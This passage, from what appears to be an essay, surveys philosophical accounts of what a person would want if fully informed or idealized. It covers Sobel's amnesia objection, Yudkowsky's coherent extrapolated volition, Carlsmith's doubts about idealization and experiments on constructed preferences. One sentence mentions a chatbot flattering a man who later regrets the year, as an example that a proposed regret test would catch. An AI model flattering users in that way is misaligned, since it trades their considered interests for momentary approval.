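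The difference may come partly from new information, since the film perhaps left out the character's friends, and partly from meeting the facts first in a stranger's story and then in her own home. Campbell calls it difficult to say whether her first judgment was impartial or merely cold, and whether her second was sensitive or merely defensive. Brandt's instruction to represent the facts in an "ideally vivid" way doesn't settle this, because both presentations were vivid.

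A defender of Brandt could show Jackie the facts in every possible way, but the order of the presentations and the time given to each could still affect her. Lewis's version narrows the choice of presentation by asking her to imagine what each life would be like to live. This works for parties and ice cream but not for an affair she never discovers, because being deceived by a husband who seems loving feels the same as being loved. Still, Velleman's objection only affects wants that change with the presentation. If Jackie would want an honest marriage however anyone presented the facts, she has a determinate want for one.

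### One advisor and many lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. He claims that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

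So an advisor can't live all the possible lives one after another, because each would affect how she experienced the next. A more promising method is for her to forget each life before living the next, then regain all her memories at the end and compare the lives. Sobel thinks this amnesia method fails too, and a small example shows where it goes wrong.

Ines is twenty-five and somewhat drawn to two ways of living. She could fill her house with friends, or she could move to the coast and live mostly alone with her books.

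1. She lives the sociable life to the end. She grows quick at reading people and comes to need company. Looking back, she is delighted, and she thinks a solitary life would have been bleak.
2. She undergoes amnesia. If it removes only her memories, she will arrive at the coast with a sociable woman's need for company and be miserable without knowing why. To make the trial fair, the procedure must also restore the tastes she had at twenty-five.
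3. She lives the solitary life to the end. She learns to love silence, and visitors tire her. She is glad of how she lived, and thinks a house full of friends would have worn her out.
4. Her memories of the sociable life return, and she has to say which life she prefers.

She must have some tastes at the fourth step, and each possible set causes a problem. If she keeps the ones she has just acquired, she remembers forty years of parties as a woman who dislikes parties, and she will choose the coast. Had she lived the two lives in the opposite order, she would have chosen the full house. If she gets back the tastes she had at twenty-five, the order stops mattering, but she remembers delights that she can't fully share. Sobel argues that suddenly recalling a life from one outlook may be very unlike living it from another. If she somehow combines both sets of tastes, she is a third woman, whose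 preferences come from an experience that neither life contains. Sobel adds that the procedure might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but an advisor who could go through all this calmly might be too unlike Ines to speak for her.

We might let each Ines score both lives and add up the scores. Suppose they give these marks out of ten:

| | Sociable life | Solitary life |
|---|---|---|
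| Ines at the end of the sociable life | 9 | 3 |
| Ines at the end of the solitary life | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The sociable life wins. But suppose the solitary Ines expresses the same preference more emphatically by giving the lives 2 and 10. The totals become 11 and 13, and the solitary life wins, although neither Ines has changed her mind about which life is better. To trust either total, we need to know that a point from one Ines means the same as a point from the other. Economists call this the problem of comparing different people's utilities. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) cites Allan Gibbard's discussion of how it also arises within one person's life.

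Campbell's procedure is more orderly. His judge compares lives two at a time, and a points system breaks ties and resolves any cycles in which life A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He grants that the ranking may be imprecise, as a ranking of many ice cream flavors would be, but says it only has to be accurate. This would help an advisor with thousands of lives to rank, but not Ines, who has one pair to compare and no agreed outlook to compare them from. Campbell does get an answer for her by having the judge consider only how satisfying each life was from the inside. If the sociable Ines was more satisfied, her life ranks higher even if the solitary Ines would have hated it. But he offers this only as an account of how good the experience of a life is. Ines could accept the result and still prefer to be the less satisfied woman at the coast.

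In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa rejects Sobel's first claim instead. He thinks an advisor could judge a life from true statements about it, without taking up the outlook of the person living it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He also objects that Sobel demands a perfection that even our most reliable everyday judgments lack. This is fair, since nobody needs to live through years of toothache to know that they don't want them. But if experience matters as little as Tupa thinks, the ice-cream reply to Enoch is much weaker, because it relies on giving people an accurate impression of what their options would be like.

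Crazy88 and a co-author consider a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom, in which several simulated versions of a person vote and trade. The versions develop from different starting times and along different paths. No single version has to remember every life, so none of them needs amnesia. They grant that the parliament may not work as a definition of what is good for someone, which has to give the right answer in every case. It might work as a way for a machine to learn roughly what someone values, which is all that Yudkowsky's proposal requires. The members would still be judging lives they hadn't lived, and someone would have to decide which versions to include.

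A more modest reply gives up the demand that every pair of lives have a winner. We can say that life A is better than life B, by Ines's lights, only if every informed version of her prefers it:

*A is better than B if and only if A ≻ᵢ B for every informed self i*

Here *A ≻ᵢ B* means that informed self *i* prefers A to B. Where the informed selves disagree, the lives are incomparable. The sociable and solitary Ineses disagree about parties, so the rule ranks neither life above the other, but both Ineses may prefer either life to one in prison. A definition of baldness can leave some heads undecided without being defective, and the same may be true of a definition of what someone wants. The rule needs to limit which selves count, since otherwise one eccentric Ines who liked prison would make prison incomparable with everything else. It is reasonable to count only the informed selves most like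 the actual Ines, though likeness is a matter of degree.

This seems to me the best reply to Sobel, but it saves the theory by conceding that there is often no fact about which of two people someone wants, deep down, to be. Michael Smith would resist this concession, because he thinks fully rational people would converge on the same desires. The reply also leaves open what Ines should do, since she can't live both lives. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone in a more awkward position, who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't.

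### Whether she would care what her advisor wants

Rosati has a different objection that applies even if an advisor can know every life. She thinks that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Many subjectivists agree, since this connection is a large part of their theory's appeal. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about her own good if it might have nothing to do with her motives. One could suppose that everyone desires to pursue her own good, whatever it turns out to be, but he answers that we can then ask why she should have that desire.

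A person may not be moved by what her fully informed self, or advisor, would want for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the case of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must empathize with her friends to know how much this hurts them, and so may want her to stop. But the actual person lacks that empathy, so the advice may move her no more than a chocolate hater would be moved by hearing that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself recommends the pie. Rosati says that she might reasonably deny that the advisor is her. Becoming fully informed would change a person so much that she might pick up traits the actual person finds repugnant.

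Sobel (1994) adds that the advisor might think her actual self would be better off dead. After she has lived every kind of brilliant life, an ordinary one may look to her the way life with a severe brain injury would look to us. The parliament does not obviously help here, since all its members might look down on the actual person in the same way. Murphy (1999) highlights Sobel's remark that we are able to value things as we do partly because of the limitations we remove from the advisor. Someone with one life may care about a friend partly because she can't have every possible friend, and an advisor who has lived ten thousand lives may not understand that attachment.

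Beaulieu defends the advisor in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati had argued that full information accounts can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives. This seems right, since Fred's hope of hating nobody is as much a fact about him as his hatred of Steve, and an informed Fred would take both into account. Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motives for the better, so the changes give her no reason to dismiss the advice. That is harder to accept. If the changes are beneficial because the advisor approves of them, Beaulieu has assumed the advisor's authority instead of defending it. If they are beneficial by some other standard, then a person's good doesn't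 depend only on her informed wants, and Enoch's watch is a fair comparison after all.

Rosati allows that we can give authority to an advisor who differs from us, as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek it. Suppose the blunt woman wanted advice because she keeps losing friends and doesn't know why. An advisor who understands her friends is what she was looking for, so she may listen even though the advisor is warmer than she is. If she asked only because she wanted to win more arguments, she has much less reason to listen.

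Rosati also doubts that the idea of an ideal advisor is coherent. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, as Norlin puts it, an advisor would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no independent personality with which to prefer one. But if she has definite tastes, they favor one of the lives. The same problem arises in the fourth step of Ines's trial.

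Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let one person appreciate conflicting outlooks, and ordinary people do manage this to some degree. A man who was devout at twenty and lost his faith at forty may remember very well what prayer meant to him. But he remembers it as someone who has lost his faith, so if he had to choose between the two lives now, his memory would make the choice better informed but not neutral.

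### How much information is enough

Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but adds more practical objections. Learning everything relevant to one's possible lives would take many lifetimes. A defender can say that the advisor is an ideal, free of our limits on time and memory. Loeb answers that nobody could be like that without breaking the laws of human psychology. The defender might reply that these laws describe only the minds we happen to have, and that physics would allow others. That is true, but the question was what Ines would want. If many different superhuman minds could have developed from hers, we need a reason to consult one rather than another.

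Norlin recommends a weaker standard, on which "full information" means all that a person is capable of knowing. The advisor then needn't appreciate every life, and Rosati might accept the theory. Brandt was already closer to this standard than Railton, since Brandt's therapy uses only available information. Loeb objects that restricting the relevant facts to the science of a person's day makes her good implausibly relative to her time. Suppose a woman a century ago drank a radium tonic on her doctor's advice, and no one alive knew that it was poisonous. She would still have wanted the tonic after learning all the available information, but drinking it was bad for her.

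Norlin's wording partly avoids this, because the woman was capable of understanding that radium is poisonous even if no one could yet tell her. One could let the advisor know any fact that the actual person could take in while remaining recognizably herself. That would correct the woman's mistake about the tonic and Fred's about the boxes, and let the butler hear what the guests were saying. But Ines still couldn't find out which life to prefer by living both, because living either one would change her in the respect she was asking about.

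## Extrapolating toward the person one wishes to be

Ines can't choose between the full house and the coast just by learning more about them. But suppose that at twenty-five she already wishes she were more sociable. An idealization procedure could work out what she would want if she were the woman she wishes to be. The imagined Ines wouldn't have to be neutral between the two lives, because the actual Ines already prefers to become one kind of person rather than the other.

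Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is the most explicit attempt to build such a wish into an extrapolation. He meant it as a goal for a very powerful AI. "Coherent" refers to agreement between people, but the rest of the proposal can be applied to one person at a time.

The extrapolated person knows more, thinks faster, is more the person she wished she were, and has grown up farther together with other people. Thinking faster can simply mean finding a better way to reach the same goal. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky includes growing up with others because he doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

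The clause about the person she wished she were goes further, because it can change the things she wants for their own sake. Yudkowsky thinks every human being is "inconsistent under reflection", in that we all have parts of ourselves we would change if we could. He also wants the extrapolation to use only the desires the person would want it to use. So anyone working out what Fred would want must first determine which of his desires he would want included.

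### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. There is no spread if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. There is some if the most anyone can say is that you have a 30 percent chance of wanting one. The uncertainty might come from quantum randomness, from facts nobody knows, or from a calculation too long to finish. Spread differs from indeterminacy because there can be a fact about what you will want even when the calculation is too long to finish, just as there is a fact about which box holds the diamond. There may not yet be such a fact if the outcome is truly random.

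*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, a person is muddled if she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. It also depends on how firm the steps were that led to the wish. Yudkowsky marks off several degrees:

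- **Ground zero** is what the person actually decides. Fred asks for box A.
- At **short distance**, he would readily agree if someone explained. Fred wants box B.
- At **medium distance**, he would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect.
- At **long distance**, the wish doesn't even annoy him, because he can't understand it at all.

### How Fred loses his wish to kill Steve

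Yudkowsky places Fred's wish not to kill Steve at medium distance. He reaches it in steps that are worth separating, because they don't all rely on the same kind of change:

1. Fred says he will kill Steve because Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him.
2. An observer who could look into Fred's mind finds that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Nothing in Fred has changed so far.
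3. The observer compares this motive with Fred's beliefs. Fred holds that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, so his decision breaks a rule of his own.
4. The observer looks at what Fred hopes to become. He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. Such beings are a myth of his people, so the observer corrects the belief and checks whether the hope survives. In Yudkowsky's story it does, and it grows stronger over the years.
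5. The observer works out what Fred would think if his hatred faded. This Fred repudiates the killing and is horrified at his earlier self.

The extrapolation keeps Fred's rule about hatred and his hope of hating nobody. It corrects his beliefs about his motive and about celestial beings. It also weakens his hatred, and he then no longer wants to kill Steve, because hatred was his only real motive. The extrapolation treats the hatred and the hope differently because Fred, before any change, wanted to lose his hatred but not his hope.

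That is why the fourth step matters. If Fred wanted to stop hating only because he believed that haters can't turn into pure energy, he would lose that wish once he learned the belief was a myth, and nothing about him would justify weakening the hatred.

Still, Fred's hope matters less in this story than it seems to. By his own rule, killing out of hatred is wrong, so he only needs to learn that he is acting from hatred to see that his decision is wrong. The clause about the person he wishes to be matters more if his principles don't settle the question. A different Fred might see nothing wrong with killing out of hatred but hope to hate nobody one day. His extrapolated volition would exclude the killing only because of that hope, and it is much less obvious that this Fred, deep down, doesn't want to kill Steve.

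Arbital's later account replaces the clause with better self-knowledge and self-control, or a better ability to modify oneself. Fred would get the power to reduce his hatred, and the result would depend on whether he used it. This test is stricter than asking what he hopes for, because people often hope for changes they would put off if they could make them at once.

A simpler procedure would keep everyone's compassion and discard everyone's hatred. Yudkowsky considers this but notes that the judgment that compassion is better itself comes from a human mind. He would rather extrapolate that judgment as part of people's wish to be better than have a programmer insert it. But then Fred may keep his hatred of Steve if he is content with it. Yudkowsky doubts that most people have no wish to be better, though he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

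### How far to go

Yudkowsky concedes that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can increase spread as well as reduce it. The person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City becomes more predictable, because a nicer version of her would move to Australia. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions. Fatima is torn between being a good daughter and being free to dance with her friends, so extrapolating her wish to be better makes her choice of friends, job and husband depend on which she would rather be, a question she can't answer.

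The clause can also add distance. Extrapolated far enough, a person might become something too powerful and alien for her present self to understand. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent probability that our very distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Distant selves should find it easier to warn us off something than to direct us toward something. (Later in the same essay he withdrew his detailed rules about this from the core of the proposal, and suggested that they might be suitable for a later stage.)

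This asymmetry makes the story about Steve more convincing, because the extrapolated Fred only tells the actual Fred not to do something. If a Fred without hatred would also want to devote his life to Steve's happiness, the actual Fred would have much less reason to do so.

Yudkowsky also concedes that starting from different reasonable definitions of "volition" might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", meaning end states that a range of starting points lead to and that the people in them approve of. He says he doesn't mind, as long as the result is a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable for someone designing a machine, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know what Fred wants deep down, because two equally good definitions might yield two different Freds, each of whom approves of who he is.

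Yudkowsky's rule is that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, so friends can extrapolate only a short distance. A friend who tries to talk Fred out of murdering Steve can't claim to be carrying out Fred's wishes if Fred still disagrees, though protecting Steve is an excellent reason to stop him. Yudkowsky allows exceptions for parents and children. He also thinks that a genie who warns Fred about a dangerous wish, and then grants it when Fred loses his temper, hasn't helped Fred.

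Yudkowsky doesn't treat even a successful extrapolation as an authority. He writes that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if humanity's extrapolated volition disagreed with him. He wants people to work out their own philosophies, because otherwise they could end up looking for answers from an extrapolation of themselves that can only find answers by consulting the extrapolation.

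### Who chooses the procedure

Fred's extrapolation depends on decisions about what to correct, what to weaken and in what order. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks who gets to make such decisions. He challenges a view he had been inclined to accept, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it after an idealization procedure. On this view, those attitudes make the thing valuable, and the procedure doesn't just help her see value that was already there. Nobody can therefore choose the procedure for its accuracy, as Enoch pointed out with his watch example.

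Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. They could make Clippy smarter and check that the words in the slot hadn't changed. A person has no such slot, only a messy mix of beliefs, feelings and habits. If a person's values are whatever the extrapolation procedure produces, nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved them. Yet some procedures must be wrong, since enough blows to the head and rewiring of the brain could make someone love suffering or eat bricks.

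One could try to specify the procedure without referring to the person's attitudes at all. Carlsmith thinks the best candidate is full information, and it does correct mistakes about means. In his example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Learning this is enough to put Alfred right. It isn't enough for Giovanni, who holds three beliefs that don't fit together:

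- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni can know every fact about suits and children and still not know which belief to give up. The usual advice is to seek *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit each other. But Giovanni would still have to decide how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions, and whether to decide when he is calm or when he is emotional. Carlsmith argues that no fact about the world settles such questions, so anyone who builds the answers into the procedure is building in values.

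Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that one could borrow the standards of reasoning that work in fields with right answers. If simplicity is a good guide in physics, Giovanni could give it the same weight in ethics. Carlsmith asks why Giovanni should. Simplicity is presumably useful in physics because the truth there is often simple. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no truth about values for a simple theory to match until the procedure is finished.

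Carlsmith doubts that full information is harmless even on its own, though it seems less open to this charge because it takes no side between Giovanni's beliefs. Some people have little interest in the truth and would choose a comfortable self-deception. Informing them overrides their wish in favor of a value they don't share. A mind able to hold all the facts might also be the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something with no human name. Galaxy Joe says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this creature understands his values better than he does or has become an alien.

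So perhaps the person herself should choose, by her actual attitudes. Yudkowsky's clause works this way, since it refers to the person she wishes she were. Carlsmith finds this attractive but sees several difficulties:

- She may be as divided about how to reflect, or whom to become, as she is about everything else. Advising her to use the best procedure is then like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on it using the best system.
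- It gives her desires about desires the special authority that Watson questioned. Carlsmith's Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't, and it isn't clear why the wish should win.
- It makes her current choice of procedure infallible. If she learned that her favorite way of reflecting would lead her to give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably start to doubt that way of reflecting.

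The last difficulty is the hardest to dismiss. A man might sincerely believe that the right way to reflect is to read one holy book and never listen to a critic. His actual attitudes make that his idealization procedure, and it will leave his other mistakes uncorrected.

Saying that he wouldn't choose this procedure if he were wiser appeals to his idealized attitudes, and nobody can find out what those are without already having a procedure for idealizing him. Yudkowsky saw this risk of circularity: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." But he thinks one can ask what a person would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the wiser person who results the same question, and repeat this until the answers stop changing.

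Working in rounds removes the circle, but someone still has to decide that knowledge and speed come first, and that decision needs a justification. A justification that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes looks like an inserted value, but if it depends on the person's actual attitudes, the man with the holy book can refuse the first round. Carlsmith adds that there is no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of him thought about a question for a thousand years, he would wonder why it wasn't a hundred copies, or a billion years.

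### Approving of what one has become

Two of Carlsmith's examples show that people's approval of a procedure after going through it would do little to settle which procedure to choose.

In the first case, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that the novel would convert her too. She has to decide whether the procedure that determines her real values includes reading it.

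| Procedure | Who she would be afterwards | What she would think of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the novel | An egoist | It opened her eyes |
| Leaves the novel out | An altruist | It would have brainwashed her |

Both procedures pass the test because each produces a woman who approves of it, so we can't use that approval to determine which of the two women she wanted, deep down, to be. Even if she predicts her conversion perfectly, she may still not know whether to read the book.

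Carlsmith's other example, which Carl Shulman suggested to him, is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals. The signals are the same in kind as those from travel, fine food or romantic love. Someone who cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. She could call the result an addiction, but she could also say that she had been missing something. This example is harder for full information theories than the novel is, because they often require a person to know what her options are like from the inside, and finding that out about the machine would change her mind.

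One possible filter would exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who could convince people of anything. But it would also count against a person's love of her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. It would allow the novel's influence if the novel persuades people through its content.

Carlsmith concludes that people's approval of the process that shaped their values is too easy to produce to be good evidence for that process. If someone could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, they could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. People who value something will usually be glad of whatever led them to pursue it. Their disapproval is more informative. If people regret going through a procedure, that counts against it, because their new values give them no automatic reason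 to complain.

A 2026 proposal for governing how AI systems influence people includes a test of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) looks back on a whole course of events, *τ*, from the preferences a person has at the end, *θ_T*. Her dissatisfaction, *D*, is high if she would then prefer some revision of events that was readily available. The requirement is that it stay within a tolerance *ε*:

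*D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε*

This requirement catches the case of a man who enjoys every evening with a flattering chatbot and later regrets the year. It doesn't catch the case of the altruist who reads the novel, because once she is an egoist she regrets nothing, so her dissatisfaction is zero. Another of the paper's several requirements would have to cover her case.

### Small steps and a parliament

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had tried to specify precisely a goal that would have a machine work out what to aim for, instead of giving it a list of aims. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he agreed that idealization doesn't really work as a definition of what is good, but he thought it a useful heuristic. To avoid self-approval that comes too easily, he suggested idealizing in "little baby steps", with the self at each step approving the next step. A person might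 first imagine herself free of danger and destructive conflict, and then let that calmer self decide how to idealize further.

Her values change in steps, from her present values *v₀* to *v₁*, then *v₂* and so on. She has to approve each change before it happens instead of afterward, judging by the values she holds at that point. The altruist would refuse to read the novel, so it wouldn't matter that the egoist would be glad she had. Carlsmith accepted that it is reasonable to defer to this kind of idealization.

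But each self can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Suppose the altruist is exhausted and approves of keeping her Sundays for herself. A few months later, rested and a little fonder of comfort, she approves of keeping her Saturdays too. After enough steps she may be the egoist from the novel, although she approved every step and would have refused the overall change at the start. We could require the woman with values *v₀* to approve every later stage as well. That would protect her from this drift, but it would also limit her to changes her present self accepts, and the idealization was meant to improve on that self.

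Christiano expects the method to lose its value once it has dealt with the most broken and urgent things about a person's situation. He says that even the early steps involve value judgments, because different ways of idealizing someone could balance her conflicting desires differently.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives some formal support for reflecting on one's values. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining her values if the cost is reasonable. As in Christiano's method, the judgment comes before the change. The paper also argues that refinement can resolve a dilemma between values that have no common measure, without inventing one, which would help Fatima. But the theorem covers only refinement, and it gives the altruist no way to determine whether the novel would refine her values or replace them.

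Another reply is to stop looking for a single route. In the parliament that Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson describe in their 2013 post, the altruist and the egoist can both have seats, and so can the informed Ines of twenty-five and the informed Ines of fifty. If the two Ineses disagree, neither has to count as the real one.

Choosing the members is still a problem. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could give the insane versions of her a majority. Or suppose ten versions of the altruist vote on whether to give away her savings. If three have read the egoist novel, the money goes to charity, but if the novel is a bestseller and seven have read it, she keeps the money. It would be odd if what she wanted deep down depended on how well a book sold. Carlsmith also objects that people who recommend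 such parliaments rarely explain how they would work, and that choosing the voting rules is itself a choice about values.

In a comment under the 2013 post, Yudkowsky says the parliament appeals to him more as a procedure someone could carry out than as an ultimate theory of ethics. He compares the problem to writing a chess program. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a computer can check, and being told that good moves are wise and well-informed doesn't give her one. Telling a machine to do what a wiser Fred would want is just as unhelpful until someone explains how to find the wiser Fred. A parliament supplies a method, which makes it useful to an engineer but less useful to someone who doubts that the engineer's choices were the right ones.

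Carlsmith comes to think that people partly choose their values instead of finding them. Horne (2022) also starts from the problem that idealization may not give a single answer. He considers a democratic solution and one based on trusteeship, and concludes that the actual person is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority over her.

### Fred and Susie

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects to trying to work out "the Fred that Fred would like to be". Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a result on him and told him it was what he really wanted. To show why, he rewrites the story about Steve as one about marriage.

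Fred decides to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. He believes sex appeal is never an appropriate reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. In fact he wants to marry her because she reminds him of his mother. If this unconscious attraction faded, he would repudiate the marriage and be disgusted with his earlier self. By the reasoning Yudkowsky applied to Steve, Fred's volition doesn't include marrying Susie.

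People who accepted the verdict about Steve may resist this one, although the steps are nearly the same. That suggests they agreed about Steve partly because they think murder is wrong, and not because the method had shown what Fred wants. The marriage story also exposes a weakness in the final step. Almost any attachment, including that of many happy couples, would fail a test that begins by removing the feelings behind it. So Fred's horror or disgust after the change adds little to the case, which rests on his wish to be rid of the feeling. The verdict about Susie isn't absurd if he sincerely wants to stop being a man who marries for lust, but it is wrong if he says so only because he was brought up to say it. The same doubt applies to his hope of hating nobody.

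Goertzel also thinks that an inconsistent person like Fred could develop into many different future Freds, depending on his surroundings and on chaotic processes in his own mind. One could average them, but different kinds of average might give different answers, and the present Fred might not regard any of these future Freds as himself. Goertzel adds that it is part of Fred's life to discover for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. A machine that worked this out and rearranged his world accordingly would take that discovery away from him.

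This last complaint is about acting on the extrapolation, which could still be correct. Yudkowsky can also accommodate much of the complaint. If Fred wants to learn about love by making his own mistakes, that wish is part of his volition too.

Goertzel's alternative is to summarize people as they are. He takes the goals and beliefs that people now have and looks for a set that does well on four criteria: it should be logically consistent, compact, similar on average to the sets people actually hold, and well supported by evidence where it contains beliefs. He intends this for a population, but it is instructive to try it on Fred alone. Once Fred knows his motive, he has these attitudes:

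- (a) He intends to kill Steve.
- (b) He believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill.
- (c) He believes that hatred is his only reason for killing Steve.

The evidence supports (c), so Fred has to give up (a) or (b). Either choice would make him consistent by changing one attitude and leave him close to the man he was. The method doesn't determine which to give up until someone decides how much a principle weighs against an intention. Fred's hope of hating nobody fits better with (b), so it might settle the choice, but it would count only as one more goal to weigh. In Yudkowsky's version, the same hope determines the direction in which Fred changes, and that is the main difference between the two proposals when applied to a single person.

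Goertzel acknowledges that his method leaves many such settings open, and he sees this as an advantage. He suspects that Yudkowsky's method would have as many if anyone spelled it out, so that changing one weight could change whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. He also suggests counting only the goals people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude the goals of people in a rage. If Fred's hatred comes and goes, that modest idealization might be enough to protect Steve.

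Goertzel's experiments with an automated reasoning system also bear on Christiano's small steps. He started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired it by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted better. Sometimes the repaired set was very different from the original, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. He grants that this isn't quite the same as extrapolating a person. But it shows that a series of small improvements can change a set of beliefs more than consistency requires.

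Recent writers on AI who discuss coherent extrapolated volition tend to keep the idea of improving on people's present wishes but give up the hope of a final answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It emphasizes practical, immediate goals for flourishing at every stage of building and using AI systems. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the proposal's framing more completely, because it denies that humanity has a hidden goal to discover.

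*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, shares Yudkowsky's preference for idealized wishes over actual ones. But it objects that his proposal is "volitional all the way down", with what people would want as the only standard of correctness. It adds a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Accuracy and competence are already part of knowing more and thinking faster, but the two proposals can differ on honesty. If the person Fred wishes to be would want a machine to deceive Fred kindly about Susie, Yudkowsky's proposal might permit the lie, while the honesty requirement in *Position* would forbid it. This protects Fred from a mistaken extrapolation, but if the extrapolation was right, it denies him something he wanted.

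## The view that there is no hidden set of wants to find

Every extrapolation starts from wants the person already has. Fred's started from a rule about hatred and a hope of hating nobody. The behavioral scientist Nick Chater denies that people have a hidden stock of such wants. In their review of his book *The Mind Is Flat*, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) summarize his thesis as the claim that we find it hard to explore our mental depths because we have none. This thesis rejects buried hopes and hidden motives, along with the rest of common-sense psychology. Collins, in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, quotes a passage in which Chater says that inner desires have guided people no more than evil spirits have possessed them.

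Chater begins with Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* describes his thought experiment, in which the train brakes, Anna lives, and the question is whether she could tell us why she jumped. Tolstoy's text doesn't settle her motives, so readers can argue about them forever. Chater thinks a real Anna would be in much the same position, interpreting her own behavior as a reader would.

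On this view, when someone asks Ines what she wants, she puts an answer together from the wording of the question, her surroundings and what she remembers of her earlier answers. She then mistakes that answer for a report of something she already wanted. A fully informed Ines would do the same with more facts, so consulting her wouldn't uncover any hidden wants.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic considers three possibilities. People might report their wants with some error, as they would their temperature, know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, or construct them when someone asks. He illustrates these with an old joke about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks several decades of experiments favor the third possibility, that people construct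 their wants when asked.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the classic experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. One pair looked like this:

| | If he wins | If he loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
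| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A student who prefers one bet should also put a higher price on it. But 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

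Carelessness doesn't explain this, because careless mistakes would go both ways, and 144 students never made the opposite reversal. Nor did the students think the choices were close. They rated the strength of their preferences at almost 3 on average, on a scale of 1 to 4, and just as high when they reversed themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people calculate differently for the two questions. Someone naming a price starts from the amount he could win and doesn't reduce it enough for the poor odds, whereas someone choosing pays more attention to the odds.

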